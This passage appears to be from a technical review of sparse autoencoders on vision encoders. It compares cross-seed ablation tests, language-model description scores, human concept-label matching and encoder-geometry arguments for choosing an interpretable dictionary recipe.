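Even a good match between two atoms doesn't guarantee that they affect the encoder in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by ablation. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from every token at a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the encoder's output changed. Then Li did the same with the matched latent from another seed's SAE. If δ and δ′ are the two changes, the pair passes when

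$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over all tokens of 500 held-out images. A second ablation with the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

Li trained five ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty in each of three settings. Li then sampled 128 latents from each dictionary and compared them with their matches in the other four, for 2,560 pairs per setting. In the last column, a strong match is a pair whose atoms and encoder weights both have cosine similarities above 0.7.

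| Encoder and layer | Latents | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second SAE whose atoms stayed random, so the passes are not due to a lenient test. The differences between settings are harder to interpret. In a preliminary setting at DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 latents, 41% passed, so doubling the width lowered the pass rate by 29 points, in line with the fall in consistency that Choi and colleagues found. The low figure at layer 6 could reflect depth, but it could also reflect low sparsity, since that dictionary had 552 active latents for a vector of 768 numbers.

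The usual threshold of 0.7 for calling two atoms the same is too low for this purpose. Li shows that the error at the edited layer itself is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the cosine similarity of the atoms, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². To stay within 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair at 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 even if both latents fire on exactly the same tokens. This formula predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and it doesn't require running the later layers.

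Li also tried replacing the first latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary, in case one run had split a feature that the other kept whole. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs without a strong match, and at most 11 of them passed. Different runs can cover the same region of activation space, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2, but their latents may still not be interchangeable in edits to an image encoder, because latents that fire on different tokens can't reproduce each other's effects with fixed weights.

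Unstable latents may matter less than you would expect from their number. On GPT-2, switching off unstable latents lowered explained variance much less than switching off stable ones, even with four times as many switched off. In Li's experiments, the latents that passed with all four other seeds also usually explained more variance than random sets of the same size, though less reliably at DINOv2's layer 11.

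Li trained the dictionaries on only 4,000 images, which the DINOv2 runs repeated about 80 times. That is fewer than the 6,144 latents, so a larger training set might raise the pass rates. Choi and colleagues have released their trained weights, and running Li's test on them would show whether ConSDL's more consistent latents also have more consistent effects.

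## Whether the usual metrics pick out the more interpretable dictionary

Reconstruction error, L0 and agreement between seeds are convenient for choosing a recipe because nobody has to look at images to measure them. But a dictionary could do well on all three and still consist of latents that nobody can describe. Two evaluations from 2026 test how well the usual metrics identify dictionaries that people can understand. One has a language model describe the latents, and the other compares the latents with human labels for the images.

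### Scoring a latent by its description

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the autointerpretability score from research on language models. A latent scores well if a short description of it is enough to predict where it fires.

They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and average the latent's activations within each cell. The chatbot LLaVA 1.5 writes a caption for every cell. They then pick the ten images on which the latent is most active. Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, receives the captions and activations (rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10) for five of these images and writes one sentence about what the active cells have in common. Gemma then receives that sentence and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and predicts the activation of all 160 cells. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

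In one case, Gemma described a latent as responding to green vegetation, and the latent scored 0.76. Gemma predicted activations of 8 or 9 for grassy cells whose true value was 5, but the score is a correlation, so it ignores this difference in scale. A high score also doesn't mean the description is complete. This one leaves out the sky, although the cells it was based on included a cloudy sky with an activation of 6, higher than the 5 for a field of grass.

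When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score for one dictionary fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the cells show. It also depends on the language model. The same dictionary scored 0.20 with the smallest Gemma 4 and between 0.33 and 0.35 with three larger versions.

They also gave the task to 21 people and kept the answers of 16. The participants saw the images instead of captions and rated cells as low, medium or high for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 images, the people's scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the images that were harder for people tended to be harder for the model too. But choosing a recipe requires a score that ranks whole dictionaries as people would, and two latents from one dictionary can't test whether a score does that.

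### Three architectures and several rankings

Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels. The images came from CUB, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs. All 27 dictionaries have 12,288 latents. The table averages each metric over the nine combinations of encoder and image set. "Vanilla" is a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and "MP" is the matching-pursuit SAE.

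| | Vanilla | TopK | MP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per patch | 6,150 | 2,440 | 100 |
| Explained variance | 95.7% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Atom's similarity to nearest token | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Highest similarity between two atoms | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Image-similarity score | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Description score | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

MP has the best description score in six of the nine combinations and Vanilla in the other three, while TopK is always last. On the image-similarity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced, Vanilla is always first, TopK second and MP last. Across the 27 dictionaries, neither score correlates strongly with the other or with any other metric. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind can establish that a dictionary is interpretable.

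That conclusion may well be right, but the table is weak evidence about the architectures, because their sparsity differs so much. The vectors have 384 dimensions for DINOv2 and 768 for the other two encoders, and Vanilla and TopK activate several times more latents than that, which makes good reconstruction easy. Batch normalisation probably explains why half of the Vanilla latents fire. It centres each latent's input at zero, the ReLU lets the positive half through, and the L1 coefficient of 10⁻⁵ was evidently too small to change this.

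The Vanilla atoms may not have changed during training. The highest similarity between two atoms is 0.3146 in all three DINOv2 dictionaries and 0.2111 in all six others. Training on different images is very unlikely to produce values that match to four decimals, and 12,288 random directions would give about 0.29 and 0.20, respectively. Either the atoms kept their initial values, or the metric was computed from the wrong weights. If the atoms are random, then a random dictionary ranked first on average for reconstruction, distinctness of atoms and image similarity, and second for descriptions.

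The image-similarity score also favours dense dictionaries. Chiaburu and colleagues compute it as

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne l} a_i\,a_l\,S_{il}$$

where a_i is the latent's activation on image i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and S_il is the similarity of two images. A latent that fires at full strength on 1% of images scores at most about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. One that fires at 0.5 on every image scores 0.05 if the average similarity is 0.2. Pach and colleagues reported scores near 0.9 for their best latents, which would be practically impossible with this formula, so they presumably divided by the total weight instead of the number of pairs. The low scores here are therefore not comparable with theirs.

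The encoder's own neurons are a useful baseline. On CUB, DINOv2's last-layer neurons had a description score of 0.28, compared with 0.35 for both Vanilla and MP, and 0.16 for TopK. By this measure, the TopK dictionary was harder to describe than the neurons it was meant to clarify. But few people would train TopK with 2,440 active latents, so this result doesn't show how TopK performs in normal use.

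The description score also leaves out most of each dictionary. It covers at most 200 latents, chosen for high average activation among those that fire often enough, so clear but rare latents don't raise a recipe's score.

### Matching latents to human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses human image labels for 312 bird attributes in CUB and 80 kinds of object in COCO. The SAEs are trained on class tokens from the last layer of CLIP and DINOv2, and all except the JumpReLU versions have k = 32.

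The test treats a latent as a yes-or-no detector and measures how well it matches a label with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Because an SAE may split one attribute over several latents, the test can combine up to three. It picks the best latent, then searches for another that covers the images the first one missed. Suppose ten images show a striped breast. A latent that fires on five of them and no other images has an F1 of 0.67. Adding a second latent that fires on four of the remaining five and on one plain-breasted bird raises the F1 to 0.90. A wider dictionary produces more matches by chance, so the test subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same width.

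A latent could still match a label for the wrong reason. One latent that matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The paper therefore uses an image generator to edit photographs, changing one bird attribute in 2,933 pairs and removing one kind of object in 2,534 pairs. The second score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here Δ_add is the average change in whether the latents for the added attribute fire, and Δ_rem is the same measure for the removed attribute. A perfect dictionary would score 2 on birds and 1 on objects, where nothing is added. The detectors for untouched attributes also switched on or off in about 21% of cases on birds and 12% on objects, so the edits sometimes altered other attributes or the latents aren't perfectly selective.

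Both scores drop sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, but the image-similarity score, averaged over all latents, barely changes. Its inventors designed it for single latents, but they and others also use the average to compare dictionaries. Pach and colleagues, for example, found a small advantage for Matryoshka this way. Since the average hardly separates trained from untrained SAEs, a gap of 0.02 between two trained ones is weak evidence that one is more interpretable.

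Inspection by eye can have the same problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares images for rarely active latents in Prisma's CLIP dictionaries and in copies with random weights. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 are clearer, but many at layers 5 and 7 are ambiguous, so the trained dictionaries don't always look clearer than the random copies.

The best width depends on the images and the sparsity rule. For CLIP on birds, label matching peaks at 256 latents for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK, 2,048 for TopK and 4,096 for JumpReLU. But TopK's response to edited birds peaks at a small width and then falls sharply, so its wide dictionaries match labels without following the attributes. On COCO, label matching levels off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. The response to edits then declines for BatchTopK and TopK, and at larger widths for JumpReLU. Matryoshka keeps improving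 up to 2,048 latents but scores lower overall. With DINOv2, the declines are milder, and on birds Matryoshka responds best at the largest widths.

The paper recommends moderate widths and a k of 16 to 32, the latter based on TopK dictionaries with 1,024 latents for CLIP. These "moderate" widths are small compared with those of most vision dictionaries. CLIP's class token has 1,024 dimensions, so a dictionary of 512 latents has an expansion factor of 0.5.

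The test may favour narrow dictionaries. A CUB image has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so the average attribute appears in roughly 10% of images. With k = 32, the average latent fires on 12.5% of images in a dictionary of 256, but on only 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096. Even three average latents from the wide dictionary would cover less than a quarter of the images with a typical attribute. Such latents might represent something finer and equally clear, such as stripes on one kind of sparrow, for which CUB has no label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because at a width of 1,024, raising k to 128 brings the average firing rate up to 12.5%, yet matching gets much worse.

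Reconstruction is a poor guide to interpretability in both evaluations. On COCO, the widest BatchTopK and TopK dictionaries reconstruct best but respond less well to edits than narrower ones. The results for TopK seem to conflict, since it does badly on descriptions but matches many labels. Sparsity is the likely reason, because Chiaburu and colleagues kept about 2,440 latents active and label matching already suffers above 32 active latents. The evaluations also use different tokens, so the ranking from one can't be used to confirm the ranking from the other.

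### Encoders and the shape of concepts

There might be no best architecture, even with equal sparsity and a perfect metric. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of encoder can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry.

A ReLU latent fires when w·x + b is positive, so it fires for every point on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts form clusters on a line from the origin, at distances 1, 2 and 3. Any latent that fires on the middle cluster also fires on at least one of the others, so no single latent can represent only the middle concept. JumpReLU has the same limit, because its threshold only moves the boundary.

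TopK keeps only the k latents with the largest inputs, so the region where a latent fires depends on all the others and can have a more flexible shape. But without biases, doubling the length of a token vector doubles every latent's input and leaves the same k latents active, so TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by length. Its fixed k is also a drawback when some concepts vary in more ways than others.

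Hindupur and colleagues used artificial data to confirm both limits. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 for one that a straight line couldn't. Another test used five clusters, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other SAEs adjusted the number of active latents for each cluster.

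They designed an alternative, SpaDE, which gives each latent a prototype, a point in activation space, and computes

$$z = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\lVert x - w_i\rVert^2\big)$$

where w_i is the prototype of latent i. Sparsemax turns these values into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. A latent is larger the closer the token is to its prototype, so it can cover a compact region, and the number of active latents can vary.

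The test on DINOv2 used dictionaries of 200 latents, trained for 50 epochs on all 261 tokens per image from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes better than those of ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, with a perfect F1 score for four classes, including French horn and gas pump.

This result supports the argument less firmly than the artificial data do. A linear classifier separates ImageNet classes well using DINOv2's image-level vectors, so a flat boundary can often separate them, and the ReLU SAE may not have learned it. The ten classes are also mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, while a real patch can be yellow, striped and part of a wing at once. Requiring latents to add up to 1 suits a choice between classes better than a list of independent properties. SpaDE could therefore do worse than other SAEs on bird attributes, and its inventors don't present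 it as the best SAE for every purpose.

The argument gives a plausible reason for rankings to change with the encoder, layer and images. To show that it explains the rankings above, someone would need to measure the shape of particular concepts in CLIP or DINOv2, then check whether the architectures predicted to fail on those concepts do fail at equal sparsity.

### Using the scores to choose a recipe

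Reconstruction and sparsity are still useful for rejecting dictionaries. A dictionary with an L0 near or above the dimension of the vector does not give a sparse description. If two dictionaries have the same L0, one that explains far less variance misses more of what the encoder represents, and edits based on its reconstructions will be less faithful. A dictionary that barely beats an untrained one at the same sparsity has probably failed to train.

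Passing these checks doesn't show that people can understand the latents. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) reports the largest human test so far, which analysed answers from 377 people. In one task, participants studied example images for a latent and clicked where it should fire on a new image. All the dictionaries were TopK with k = 38. The dictionaries for two encoders trained on labels had almost the same explained variance, about 71.5%, but people scored 80 on the small encoder and 86 on the base-size one. SigLIP's dictionary had the highest explained variance, 90%, but people scored only 71 on it.

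Cross-seed consistency didn't identify the clearer latents either. When Colin and colleagues kept only latents with a counterpart in a second training run, the scores moved by at most 3.3 points, up for some encoders and down for others. People did better with encoders whose latents fired in small, concentrated areas. But the study used one recipe for all six encoders, so it can't show that a recipe producing more concentrated latents would make them easier to understand.

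Averaging many metrics is unlikely to show which of several similar SAEs is best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines SAEBench, a collection of tests for language-model SAEs. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs had very different architectures, but only 0.08 among variants of Matryoshka.

A better way to choose between two plausible recipes is to train both at the same L0 with several seeds and score a random sample of latents from each. The sample should include rare latents, and the scorers should also rate neurons from the encoder and latents from an untrained SAE, without knowing which are which. For a task with labelled images, matching latents to the labels takes less work and measures more directly what the task needs, provided the labels are fine enough to capture the distinctions that matter. If the two recipes' scores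 differ no more than the scores of two seeds of the same recipe, it makes sense to choose the recipe that trains faster.
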